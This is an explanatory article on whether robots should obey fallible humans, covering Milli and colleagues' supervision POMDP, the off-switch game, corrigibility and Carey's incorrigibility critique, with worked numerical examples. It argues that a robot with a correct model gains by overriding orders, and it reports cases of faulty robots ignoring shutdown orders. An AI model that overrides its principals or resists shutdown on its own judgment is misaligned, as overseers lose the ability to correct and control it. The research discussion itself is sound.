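# Should a robot obey a human who makes mistakes? Obedience, performance and the cost of a wrong model

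## What does it mean for a robot to obey or override a fallible human?

Researchers who study robot obedience ask whether a robot should carry out every order from the person it works for, or sometimes do something else because the order looks like a mistake. "Robot" here means any autonomous system, including software. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) starts from two cases. If a self-driving car is going too fast in snow and its owner tries to take over, the car should let her. If a child in the car switches on manual driving by accident, the car should keep control.

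The car receives the same order both times, but the owner's order probably serves her interests and the child's probably doesn't. A car that always obeys or never obeys will get one of the two cases wrong. To get both right, the car needs to estimate what the person wants and how far to trust her orders. Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a mathematical model to compare robots that always obey with robots that can override orders. They proved that a robot with a correct model of an imperfect person can earn more reward than one that follows her every order, but this advantage depends heavily on the model being correct.

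### Where the question came from

Programmers met a mild version of the problem in the 1960s. *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (Teitelman, 1969) described PILOT, a system that sat between a programmer and her programs and took corrective action when one of them hit an error. The idea became known as "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, and later shipped with Interlisp, a programming environment from Xerox PARC. If a user typed PRETTYPRNT, DWIM searched the functions she often used, found PRETTYPRINT, told her about the change and carried on. It made most corrections without asking in "trusting" mode. In "cautious" mode it asked first, but it went ahead with most corrections if she didn't answer in time.

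The Interlisp manual defended DWIM's automatic corrections on the grounds that a wrong guess did no harm, because the program had already stopped on an error and the user could undo the correction. It admitted one exception, a correction that started something destructive before the user could interrupt. The argument is reasonable for spelling mistakes but doesn't apply to a car that keeps control when its driver tells it to hand over the wheel. DWIM stepped in when the literal command had failed, whereas the car overrides an order it could have carried out.

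Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, considered orders that a machine can follow exactly and still do damage. In one example, a construction robot fills a pothole as told but leaves the steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They proposed two kinds of rules to prevent such damage. A "dont-disturb" rule, such as never deleting a file that has no copy on tape, outranks any order, so the agent must either find another way to carry out the order, such as copying the file first, or refuse. A "restore" rule, such as compressing files again after use, gives way to an order if the two conflict. The designer writes all of these rules in advance, and the agent disobeys when a rule forbids the action, without estimating what its user values.

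Safety researchers have worried most about the order to stop. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers step in to correct it, even though a rational agent has default reasons to resist a shutdown or a change to its preferences. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes the fuller version of this definition, which also rules out deceiving the programmers and requires the system to repair or report broken safety measures and to make sure that any new agent it creates is corrigible too. A corrigible robot in this sense can override an order about which road to take, but it can't ignore the off switch.

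*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses when a robot that maximises a person's reward does better by leaving its off switch enabled. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know what it is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce the action and wait while she either allows it or presses the switch. If she is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because she stops exactly the actions that would hurt her. If she makes mistakes, the best choice depends on how sure the robot is that the action is good. Suppose the action is worth either +1 or -1 and she makes the wrong call one time in five. A robot that is 60% sure the action is good expects 0.2 from acting and 0.4 from waiting, so it waits. At 90% the figures are 0.8 and 0.7, so it acts without waiting. The paper gives the example of a car taking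 an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

The game is played once, and the robot's 60% or 90% is an input. Milli and colleagues remark that this treats the robot's uncertainty "in the abstract", when in practice a robot would have to learn what a person wants from what she does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) addresses this a little by having the human first communicate her preferences. The robot estimates her utilities from the message before it decides whether to defer, but there is still only one exchange. In Milli and colleagues' model, the human gives orders repeatedly, and the robot treats each one as evidence about her.

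### Who knows what, and who moves when

The model rests on four assumptions:

- The human and the robot share one reward. Whatever is good for her counts as good for the robot, so they have no conflict of interest.
- She knows the *reward parameters*, the weights that say how much she values each feature of an action. The robot doesn't.
- The robot can learn about these weights from her orders.
- She may give orders that are not the best ones for her.

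In each round, the human and the robot both see the state of the world. The human orders an action, and the robot sees the order and takes an action, which may or may not be the one she ordered. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) says that the human only suggests actions and the robot decides each turn whether to follow. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a robot helps a person whose goals it has to work out.) The robot never sees a score for how much she liked an action, so it can learn what she wants only from her orders.

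Milli and colleagues call the general form a *supervision POMDP*. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step while part of the situation stays hidden from it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no memory of how things got there. The supervision POMDP has seven parts, $\langle S, \Theta, A, R, T, P_0, \gamma \rangle$:

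| Symbol | What it stands for | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | states of the world | road, weather, speed |
| $\Theta$ | possible reward parameters; the true one, $\theta$, never changes | how the owner weighs time against safety |
| $A$ | actions, which are also the possible orders | slow down, keep going, hand over the wheel |
| $R$ | the reward for an action in a state, given $\theta$ | how good the result is for her |
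| $T$ | the probability of each next state | how the car moves on snow |
| $P_0$ | the probabilities of the starting state and of $\theta$ | what the designers know about owners in general |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less | |

A general POMDP, such as the one in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), also lists the observations an agent might receive and the probability of each. The supervision POMDP can leave these out because the robot always observes the state and the order.

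The robot can use the whole history of states, orders and actions, but the human's order depends only on the present state and on $\theta$. She doesn't react to earlier overrides by repeating herself, exaggerating or giving up on the robot. Real people surely do some of these things, so the assumption is substantive, but it lets the robot treat every order as the same kind of evidence.

Two simplifications make the model easy to calculate with. The first is that reward is a weighted sum of features:

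$$R(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers that describes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ holds one weight for each number. Suppose the numbers are minutes saved and points of skid risk added, and that keeping up speed saves 4 minutes and adds 2 points of risk compared with slowing down. For an owner with weights 1 and -5, keeping up speed is worth 4 - 10 = -6. For an owner in more of a hurry, with weights 1 and -1, it is worth 4 - 2 = +2. The car already has the values 4 and 2 but has to learn the weights.

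The second simplification is that each round's state is independent of what came before, which turns the POMDP into a repeated game. No action has consequences beyond its own round, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. The robot also never has to choose between earning reward and gathering information, as learning agents usually do. However, the repeated game leaves out irreversible acts. A bad override loses only one round's reward, whereas in a car on snow it could do lasting harm.

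### A human who errs, and two kinds of robot

A *rational* human always orders the best action. A *noisily rational* human orders better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities

$$P(\text{she orders } a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a;\theta)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a';\theta)/\beta}}$$

$Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. In the repeated game, the action doesn't affect later rounds, so $Q$ is just the reward $\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$. The noise parameter $\beta$ sets how often the human errs. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit, her orders become completely random.

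The formula makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. With two actions and a $\beta$ of 1.44, she orders the worse one 33% of the time if the better one is worth 1 unit more, 20% if it is worth 2 units more, and about 6% if it is worth 4 units more. That may describe a distracted adult, but it seems a poor description of the child in the car, who is no more careful with the driving mode than with the radio. Carey's robots use a different model of noise, in which the human gives the best order except in a small fixed share of rounds, when she picks an action at random whatever is at stake.

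The simplest robot to face her is the *blindly obedient* one. If $h$ is the history of states and orders up to and including the present round, and $o_n$ is the order in round $n$, its policy is

$$\pi_R(h) = o_n$$

The alternative uses *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem starts from behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. A *preference-learning robot* applies this to the human's orders. It forms an estimate $\hat{\theta}_n$ of her reward parameters and takes the action that is best on that estimate:

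$$\pi_R(h) = \arg\max_a \; Q(s_n, a; \hat{\theta}_n(h))$$

The history includes the current order, so a robot that decides against the order has already counted it as evidence. An *override* is any round in which the robot chooses an action that differs from the order.

Preference-learning robots differ in how they estimate $\theta$ from orders. The *Bayesian robot* starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for $\theta$ before any orders arrive. It updates these probabilities with each order and acts on the average $\theta$ under them. The *maximum-likelihood robot* uses no prior and picks the $\theta$ that makes the orders so far most probable.

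### Two numbers for comparing robots

Milli and colleagues measure a robot's *obedience* in round $n$ as the probability that its action matches the order:

$$O_n = P(\pi_R(h) = o_n)$$

This measures whether the robot agrees with the human, regardless of why. A car that ignored its owner and always slowed down in snow would score a perfect 1 if the owner always ordered it to do so. Carey and Everitt define obedience more strictly. Their definition covers only shutdown, and it requires the system to shut down with certainty if an intervention makes the human request it, whatever she would otherwise have requested. The car might fail a test of that kind, because the test changes the order and checks whether the behaviour changes to match.

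The *autonomy advantage* is the expected reward of the robot's own choice minus the expected reward of following the order:

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_n, \pi_R(h)) - R(s_n, o_n)\right]$$

When $\Delta$ is positive, the human is better off with this robot than with a blindly obedient one, and when it is negative, she is worse off. $\Delta$ is zero for the blindly obedient robot because it always does what the human orders. *The Off-Switch Game* uses $\Delta$ in nearly the opposite sense, to measure what the robot gains by deferring.

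### A two-option example

The simplest case that still contains the whole problem has two actions, A and B, and a single reward parameter, $\theta$, that is either +1 or -1. Action A has the feature value +1 and action B has -1. If $\theta = +1$, A earns +1 and B earns -1; if $\theta = -1$, the rewards swap. The parameter stays the same in every round, so the same action is always right. The human knows which action that is, but the robot doesn't, and before the first order it considers both values of $\theta$ equally likely.

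Each round she orders A or B, and in 20% of rounds she orders the wrong one. This makes her a noisily rational human with a particular $\beta$. The right action is worth 2 units more than the wrong one, so the formula for her orders becomes

$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2/\beta}}$$

Setting this to 0.8 gives $e^{2/\beta} = 4$, and so $\beta = 2/\ln 4$, or about 1.44.

With only two actions, overriding always means doing the opposite of what she said. If her order was wrong, the override turns a -1 into a +1 and gains 2 units. If her order was right, it loses 2. The autonomy advantage in any round is therefore

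$$\Delta_n = 2\,P(\text{robot overrides a wrong order}) - 2\,P(\text{robot overrides a right order})$$

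## Why does a robot that follows every order lose value?

In a round where the robot carries out the order, its action and the order earn the same reward, so the round adds nothing to the autonomy advantage. Any gain or loss has to come from rounds with an override:

$$\Delta_n = P(\text{override}) \times \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_n,\pi_R(h)) - R(s_n,o_n) \mid \text{override}\right]$$

A robot can therefore have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys ($\Delta > 0 \Rightarrow O < 1$; Remark 1 in Milli and colleagues), because a robot that always obeys earns exactly what the human's orders earn. In the two-option example, that is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 per round on average. The robot will still average 0.6 after a thousand rounds, although by then the record of her orders would leave almost no doubt about which action is right for her.

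Remark 1 doesn't imply that a robot gains by disobeying. A robot that did the opposite of every order would earn -0.6. To gain anything, the robot has to override orders mostly when they are wrong, without knowing the reward parameters.

### Acting on the average of what she might want

Theorem 1 identifies the robot that does this best. After any history $h$ of states and orders, the robot has a *posterior*, which is its set of probabilities for $\theta$ once it has taken the orders into account. In the repeated game it should simply pick the action with the highest expected reward under the posterior. Because reward is a weighted sum of features, this expected reward takes a simple form:

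$$\mathbb{E}\left[\theta^{\top}\phi(s_n,a) \mid h\right] = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid h]^{\top}\phi(s_n,a)$$

The average of the rewards equals the reward at the average weights. Suppose the car in the snow considers the weights (1, -5) and (1, -1) equally likely. Keeping up speed saves 4 minutes and adds 2 points of risk, so its reward is either 4 - 10 = -6 or 4 - 2 = 2, which averages to -2. The average weights, (1, -3), also give 4 - 6 = -2. So the best robot acts on the posterior mean of $\theta$, as the Bayesian robot does.

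This shortcut depends on the reward being a weighted sum. Suppose instead that $\theta$ stood for the side on which the owner wants to pass an obstacle, -1 for left and +1 for right. If both were equally likely, the average would be 0, and a car that acted on it would drive into the obstacle. The robot would instead need to average each action's reward over the possible values of $\theta$.

The second half of Theorem 1 is that this robot's advantage is never negative in any round. The proof is short. Whatever the history, the order $o_n$ is one of the actions the robot could take, so its best action must look at least as good as the order:

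$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R(s_n,a) \mid h] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[R(s_n,o_n) \mid h]$$

Averaging both sides over all possible histories gives $\Delta_n \geq 0$. The robot can always obey, and it disobeys only when it expects a better result from another action.

The proof of Theorem 1 does not use the soft-max rule, the formula for a noisily rational human. The theorem holds for any pattern of human error that the robot's beliefs allow for. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dismisses the soft-max rule as typically unrealistic. That objection is a problem for a robot that relies on the rule, but it does not affect the theorem.

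A closely related result in decision theory is I. J. Good's 1967 proof that someone who maximises expected utility, and who is certain to update her beliefs by Bayes's rule, can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their off-switch result as exactly analogous. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the analogy is looser than they suggest, because a robot that defers has to do what the human says instead of making its own choice after hearing the answer.

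His example is a robot that may book a hotel for Alice. The booking is worth somewhere between -10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking and then obeying is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, but only about 39.7 if it is wrong 2% of the time. At that error rate, asking her and letting the robot decide is also worth 40, because the robot would book the hotel even if she said no.

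Milli and colleagues' robot is of this last kind, so Theorem 1 is closer to Good's theorem than the off-switch result is. The hotel example also shows that the theorem guarantees little about control, because a robot can satisfy it while ignoring every answer it gets. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that a robot has an incentive to listen if it can still ignore us.

### Three rounds of the two-option example

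The robot starts with even odds on A and B. The human orders the right action four times as often as the wrong one, so each order for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4, and each order for B divides them by 4.

After the first order, the robot is 80% sure that the order is right. It obeys, and the advantage is zero.

In round two, she either repeats her first order or switches. If she repeats it, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the robot obeys. If she switches, the two orders cancel out, the odds are even again, and both actions have an expected reward of zero. The robot's advantage in round two is therefore zero whether it follows the new order or sticks with the first. If it sticks with the first, it overrides her in the 32% of cases where the orders differ, and half of those overrides help and half hurt.

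Ties like this one require a rule for whether the robot follows the order. For a later theorem, Milli and colleagues assume that it does whenever the order is among the best actions. Their statements about when the best robot is blindly obedient require the same rule, since otherwise a disobedient robot could earn exactly as much as an obedient one.

In round three there is always a majority, and the robot follows it. It overrides only when the first two orders agree and the third one differs:

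| First two orders | Third order | Share of cases | Robot | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both right | right | 51.2% | obeys | 0 |
| both right | wrong | 12.8% | overrides | +2 |
| one right, one wrong | right | 25.6% | obeys | 0 |
| one right, one wrong | wrong | 6.4% | obeys | 0 |
| both wrong | right | 3.2% | overrides | -2 |
| both wrong | wrong | 0.8% | obeys | 0 |

The robot overrides in 16% of cases. In 12.8 of these percentage points the override corrects a mistake, and in 3.2 it spoils a correct order. The autonomy advantage is therefore

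$$\Delta_3 = 2 \times (0.128 - 0.032) = 0.192$$

The expected reward rises from 0.6 to 0.792, and the share of rounds with the right action rises from 80% to 89.6%. The remaining errors occur mostly because the robot obeys wrong orders that it has no grounds to doubt.

The human's fallibility alone doesn't make an override worthwhile. She is just as error-prone in rounds one and two as in round three, but in the first two rounds the robot knows too little to tell her mistakes from her correct orders. A robot that overrides 16% of orders at random has an obedience of 84% in round three, the same as the Bayesian robot's, but four out of five of its overrides spoil a correct order, and its advantage is -0.192. The obedience score can't distinguish between the two robots, even though the random one harms her exactly as much as the Bayesian one helps her.

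### When the best robot always obeys

According to Theorem 3, the optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational, meaning that the human never gives a suboptimal order.

Start with a rational human and a robot that knows she is rational. Each order lets the robot rule out every $\theta$ under which that order would have been a mistake. Write $\Theta(h)$ for the values that survive all the orders so far. Every one of them ranks the current order at least as high as any other action:

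$$\theta^{\top}\phi(s_n,o_n) \geq \theta^{\top}\phi(s_n,a) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta(h) \text{ and every action } a$$

If the order is at least as good as the alternatives under every surviving $\theta$, it is at least as good on average, so the robot should obey even if it is still very unsure about its owner's values. Suppose the car knows that its owner puts a weight of 1 on each minute saved, and she orders it to slow down. Keeping up speed must then be worth less than zero to her, so her weight on skid risk is below -2. The car can't tell whether that weight is -3 or -30, but slowing down is right in both cases.

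In the other direction, suppose that the best robot always obeys, so its advantage is zero in every round. Milli and colleagues also prove (as Theorem 2) that a robot whose estimate of $\theta$ converges on the truth approaches the largest advantage possible with this human. That largest advantage must then be zero, which can only happen if she has no mistakes to correct. So a human who keeps making mistakes will eventually reveal enough about her values for the robot to recognise some of those mistakes.

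This half of the proof requires the robot's beliefs to converge, and for that Milli and colleagues cite Diaconis and Freedman (1986), *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*. Their condition is that the prior gives "non-zero mass" to the true $\theta$. Taken literally, this condition fails in their own experiments, because they draw $\theta$ from a normal distribution, which gives every single value probability zero. Diaconis and Freedman report a weaker condition for smooth models with finitely many parameters. The true value has to lie in the prior's *support*, the smallest closed set that has probability 1. A normal prior meets this condition because its support is the whole space. With infinitely many parameters, the condition isn't sufficient, and a Bayesian can become more certain of a wrong answer as data come in.

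Convergence also requires that the orders carry information. If a human orders A or B by tossing a coin, the robot learns nothing from her orders, so with an even prior its odds never change and every round is a tie. A robot that breaks ties in favour of the order will always obey her, even though she is not at all rational. Theorem 3 needs to exclude this case, and the noisily rational formula excludes it for any finite noise parameter, as long as the actions differ in value.

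"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) shows an earlier, similar result. If the robot is already certain what an action is worth to the human, waiting for her decision is optimal only if she is rational. In the repeated game, the robot starts out uncertain but approaches certainty as orders accumulate, so it ends up in much the same position.

No real person is rational in this sense, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption of rationality untenable in many situations. Chess is a good test of rationality because both players see the whole board and know what they want. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) describes work by Anderson and colleagues (2016), who took positions with at most five pieces, compared human moves with perfect play, and modelled how errors vary with difficulty, skill and time. If people make mistakes with five pieces, they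 will also make them when giving orders to a car. In practice, Theorem 3 therefore means that a robot with a correct model will sooner or later have a reason to disobey anyone.

### What the guarantee rests on

Theorem 1 takes two lines to prove because the assumptions do most of the work:

- The robot's reward is the human's reward, and it depends only on the state and the action.
- The human and the robot see the same state.
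- Each round stands alone. In the full supervision POMDP, the best robot still does at least as well as an obedient one in total, but it might give up reward in one round to learn something useful for later ones.
- The robot's prior is correct, so is its model of how the human gives orders, and it updates its beliefs exactly.
- Success means a higher average reward.

Theorem 3 assumes that the human's way of giving orders doesn't change over time, in addition to the conditions on ties, support and informative orders.

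The average in Theorem 1 is taken over owners as well as rounds, so an individual owner can still do worse with a robot that overrides orders. Suppose that 90% of owners want A, 10% want B, and the robot knows this, so its odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of A. If the first order is for B, the odds drop to 9 to 4, which still favours A, so the robot overrides the order. Across all owners, this override is right in 18% of first rounds and wrong in 8%, which gives an average advantage over obedience of 2 × (0.18 - 0.08) = 0.2. But an owner who wants B gets A in the first round whatever she orders. She earns -1, whereas a blindly obedient robot would have earned her 0.6 on average.

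Now suppose the robot believes the 90% figure, but owners are in fact evenly split. It overrides the same orders as before, but these overrides are now right in 10% of first rounds and wrong in 40%. The advantage is 2 × (0.10 - 0.40) = -0.6, while the robot still calculates +0.2.

Carey objected in his 2017 reply that Theorem 1 applies only if the robot's posterior is correct, which it won't be if a programmer supplies a wrong reward function or prior. Overriding orders can then reduce the reward, and Carey constructed games in which a faulty robot ignores an order to shut down. He considers such faults realistic because nobody can do exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values. Designers will have to rely on heuristics and approximations, any of which could contain a bug or a misunderstanding. Neth also notes that exact updating is at least as hard as the travelling salesperson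 problem.

Milli and colleagues don't dispute any of this. They write that a robot's models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be incorrect, and that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." The disagreement is over how much a theorem about a perfect model helps someone who has to build an imperfect one.

Whether a posterior based on a wrong prior converges on the truth depends on how the prior is wrong, so Carey overstates the point when he writes that it won't. In the example with odds of 9 to 1, an owner who wants B needs to give only two more orders for B than for A to bring the odds down to 9 to 16, and the robot then chooses B. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) contains a similar result for linear regression, a standard method for fitting a weighted sum to data. The error from a prior centred on the wrong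 value fades as data accumulate, but if the prior leaves out a feature, some error remains however much data the learner sees. Similarly, a robot that starts out certain that everyone wants A will never learn that an owner wants B, because no number of orders can raise a probability of zero.

This also limits Neth's broader worry about robots that are uncertain about human values. Such robots were appealing partly because nobody would have to write down the correct reward function. But if humans sometimes send misleading signals, whether the robot listens to them depends on its prior, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. The worry seems right for a decision the robot makes once, such as a permanent change to the climate. It is less serious when there are many rounds with small stakes, because the robot can use orders to correct any prior that doesn't rule out the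 truth.

The assumption that the human and the robot see the same state can fail because either may know something the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot missing a key fact may choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous. If a self-driving car's owner sees black ice that its sensors miss, her order to slow down looks like a mistake given the car's data.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) studies the opposite case, using a guide dog and its handler. The handler can tell which commands lead to her goal, but only the dog can tell which of the others are harmful. The dog's best strategy is to refuse the harmful commands and obey all the rest, even if she chooses as well as her knowledge allows. She isn't rational by the standard of Theorem 3, because some of her commands aren't the best ones. She isn't noisily rational either,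 because a handler who can't see the road is as likely to step in front of a lorry as into a puddle. A robot that assumed noisy rationality would take her command to step off the kerb as strong evidence that stepping off was good for her.

The dog in this game also has its own reward. It earns +1 for each harmful command it refuses and loses 1 for each harmless command it refuses, but it gets nothing for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky show that this gives the dog an incentive to enter "safety traps", sets of states from which no harmless action leads towards the goal. There the dog can keep earning reward by refusing harmful commands while the handler makes no progress. They argue that optimal play still gets the handler to the goal if it is reachable from the start. Even so, a robot with its own reward can gain from disobedience that doesn't help the human. This can't happen in Milli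 and colleagues' model, because the robot and the human share one reward.

The shared reward also leaves out who made the decision, since it depends only on what the robot does. A person who would rather make her own mistakes than have a robot correct them loses something with every override, and the autonomy advantage doesn't include that loss.

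## How large is the gain from overriding, and how soon does it come?

By Theorem 1, a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, but the theorem would hold even if the gain were almost zero. In Theorem 2, Milli and colleagues show that as the robot learns, its autonomy advantage approaches a ceiling equal to the reward the human loses through her own mistakes.

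### The ceiling

Write $a^*_n$ for the best action in round $n$ and $o_n$ for the order. The ceiling is

$$\bar{\Delta}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_n,a^*_n) - R(s_n,o_n)\right]$$

The most a robot can gain by overriding the human is the difference between what the best choices would earn and what her orders earn. In the two-option example, the best choices would earn 1 per round and her orders earn 0.6, so the robot can gain at most 0.4 per round. Each error loses 2 units, so if she errs in a share $e$ of rounds, the maximum gain is $2e$ per round.

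Theorem 2 applies to any preference-learning robot whose estimate of the reward parameters converges to the true value, $\theta$. The proof considers two cases. If the estimate equals $\theta$, the robot picks the best action and its gain reaches the ceiling. If it doesn't, the robot may choose badly, but its loss is limited because rewards are bounded. Wrong estimates become less and less likely as orders accumulate, so the average loss shrinks to zero.

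Taken literally, this proof needs an estimate that is eventually exactly right. A maximum-likelihood robot can manage that in the two-option example, where it only has to choose between +1 and -1. It can't when the weights could be any real numbers, because its estimate then gets closer and closer to $\theta$ without ever hitting it. The result survives, because a near miss costs little. Suppose the robot takes action $\hat{a}$ when $a^*$ is best. Under its own estimate $\hat{\theta}$, action $\hat{a}$ looked at least as good, so

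$$\theta^{\top}\left[\phi(a^*) - \phi(\hat{a})\right] \leq (\theta - \hat{\theta})^{\top}\left[\phi(a^*) - \phi(\hat{a})\right]$$

The left side is the human's loss, and the right side shrinks as the estimate improves. If the car's estimate of the weight its owner gives to skid risk is off by 0.1, and its two options differ by 2 points of risk, she loses at most 0.2 from a wrong choice between them.

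The ceiling on the advantage does not depend on the robot. All preference-learning robots whose estimates converge end up with the same advantage, so the choice between them affects only how fast they reach it and how they behave until then.

Remark 2 follows directly. If two people have the same values and face the same decisions, perfect choices would earn both the same amount. The person whose orders earn less therefore has more to gain from a robot that overrides her.

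The reward a human loses depends on the size of her mistakes as well as how often she makes them. When the noisily rational human with a $\beta$ of 1.44 chooses between two actions and the better one is worth 1 unit more, she errs 33% of the time and loses 0.33 per round on average. Her average loss rises to 0.40 if the gap is 2 units, but falls to 0.24 at 4 units and about 0.01 at 10 units. She hardly ever errs when the gap is that large, so the robot has the least to correct in the choices that matter most.

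The maximum gain from overriding depends on the noise formula. Someone who orders the wrong action in 20% of rounds whatever the stakes would lose 2 units per round on the 10-unit choices, about two hundred times as much as under a formula in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise. For a self-driving car, the maximum gain on dangerous roads depends mostly on whether drivers get more careful as the danger rises.

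### Why a worse decision-maker is a slower teacher

A high ceiling is worth little if the robot takes very long to approach it. In the two-option example, the robot follows the majority of the orders so far. In an odd-numbered round there is always a majority, and the autonomy advantage is

$$\Delta_n = 2e - 2\,P(\text{the majority of the first } n \text{ orders is wrong})$$

The first term is the ceiling and the second is what the robot loses through its own remaining mistakes. A higher error rate raises both. (Each even-numbered round has the same advantage as the round before it, because the extra order can only confirm the majority or produce a tie.)

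| Round | Advantage if she errs in 20% of rounds | Advantage if she errs in 40% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.284 | 0.165 |
| 7 | 0.333 | 0.220 |
| 15 | 0.392 | 0.374 |
| 17 | 0.395 | 0.402 |
| limit | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In round 3, the robot gains twice as much from overriding a human who makes 20% errors as from overriding one who makes 40%. The second human makes twice as many mistakes, but the robot can't yet tell which of her orders are mistaken. The gain from overriding her becomes the larger of the two in round 17. By then it has reached only half of its maximum, while the gain from overriding the first human has reached almost all of its own. The robot passes 90% of the maximum gain in round 9 with the first human, but only after about 75 rounds with the second.

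The error rate at which overriding helps most therefore depends on how long the robot has been learning. In round three, the advantage is $2e(1-e)(1-2e)$, which is highest at an error rate of about 21%. By round seven, the advantage is slightly larger with a human who errs 30% of the time than with one who errs 20% (0.348 against 0.333). The best error rate keeps rising towards 50% in later rounds, but at exactly 50% the orders are random and the robot learns nothing.

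What the human has gained in total takes longer to turn around. Over the first ten rounds, the robot adds 2.3 units for the human with 20% errors and 1.5 for the one with 40%, and the second total doesn't pass the first until round 31. If the robot goes on for ever, the total it loses relative to the ceiling comes to

$$\frac{4e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}$$

This is 1.8 units at 20% errors and 24 units at 40%. Dividing each figure by its ceiling gives about four and a half rounds in the first case and 30 in the second. The result is the same as if the robot had obeyed every order for that many rounds and then chosen perfectly. A household robot that takes orders every day would get through 30 rounds quickly. A robot that helps someone choose a house would probably never reach 30, so the ceiling hardly matters for that person.

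### The 2017 simulations

The two-option robot has to learn one yes-or-no fact. Milli and colleagues simulated a harder problem, with ten actions in each round and ten features for each action. At the start of an episode, they drew the human's ten weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each round, they drew every feature of every action from the same distribution. The simulated human was noisily rational with a $\beta$ of 2, and the robot used maximum likelihood.

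In this design, a perfect robot would earn some 40% more than a blindly obedient one. For a given human, the values of the ten actions are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the length of her weight vector, about 3.08 on average. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best action is worth about 4.7. Obeying the human's orders earns roughly 3.4, so overriding them can add at most about 1.4.

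Milli and colleagues plotted the advantage over the first 100 rounds alongside its ceiling. The maximum-likelihood robot earned more than the obedient one, and its advantage converged to the ceiling while its obedience fell. In a second experiment, they varied $\beta$ from 1 to 10 and compared the advantage at the start, after 10, 100 and 500 rounds, and in the limit. As Remark 2 implies, the advantage had a higher limit with noisier humans, and the robot approached that limit more slowly.

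Some rough arithmetic shows why 500 rounds were needed. A human with a $\beta$ of 10 earns only about 0.9 from her own orders, so the ceiling on the gain from overriding her rises to about 3.9. But her orders are close to random. After 100 of them, the usual large-sample approximation gives a typical error of about 1.1 in each estimated weight, as large as the weights themselves. With a $\beta$ of 2, the typical error after 100 orders is about 0.25. The robot would need about twenty times as many orders from the noisier human to estimate the weights as precisely.

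The robot also learns slowly because it never observes the reward for its actions and the human doesn't choose her orders to teach it. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the repeated game as a modified "contextual bandit". In an ordinary contextual bandit, a learner sees a situation, picks an action, observes the reward and moves on to an unrelated situation.

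A human who did think about teaching could speed up the robot's learning. Hadfield-Menell's thesis also models people who act partly to show the robot what they want, and finds that this can be much more efficient than methods based on imitation. In a related problem, where the human doesn't yet know which option is best either, she can use her choices purely as a code. The pair can then learn as fast as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes her choices differently from how she encoded them.

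### When mistakes carry information

More errors slow the robot down in the two-option example because they bring the human's choices closer to random. If she were wrong in 80% of rounds and the robot knew it, the robot would do the opposite of her first order and gain 1.2 units on average. A noisily rational human with two actions could not be wrong that often, since she picks the better one at least half the time, but other kinds of mistake can also be informative.

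Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well a robot could work out their rewards by watching them act. One test simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that weighted speed differently. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward was. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The short-sighted drivers drove worse, but their actions showed the robot what they wanted.

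The researchers scored the robot by its log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A robot that considers all four rewards equally likely scores 1.386. After watching the seven-step driver, the robot scored 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. After watching the three-step driver, it scored 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of about 50% on the true reward, up from 25%.

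The same effect appeared outside driving. Chan and colleagues tried eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems. For seven of the kinds, there was at least one strength from which the robot learned more after seeing 30 steps than it did from perfectly rational behaviour. It learned less from many other settings, especially the extreme ones. Loss aversion, modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's work, was the only kind that never helped.

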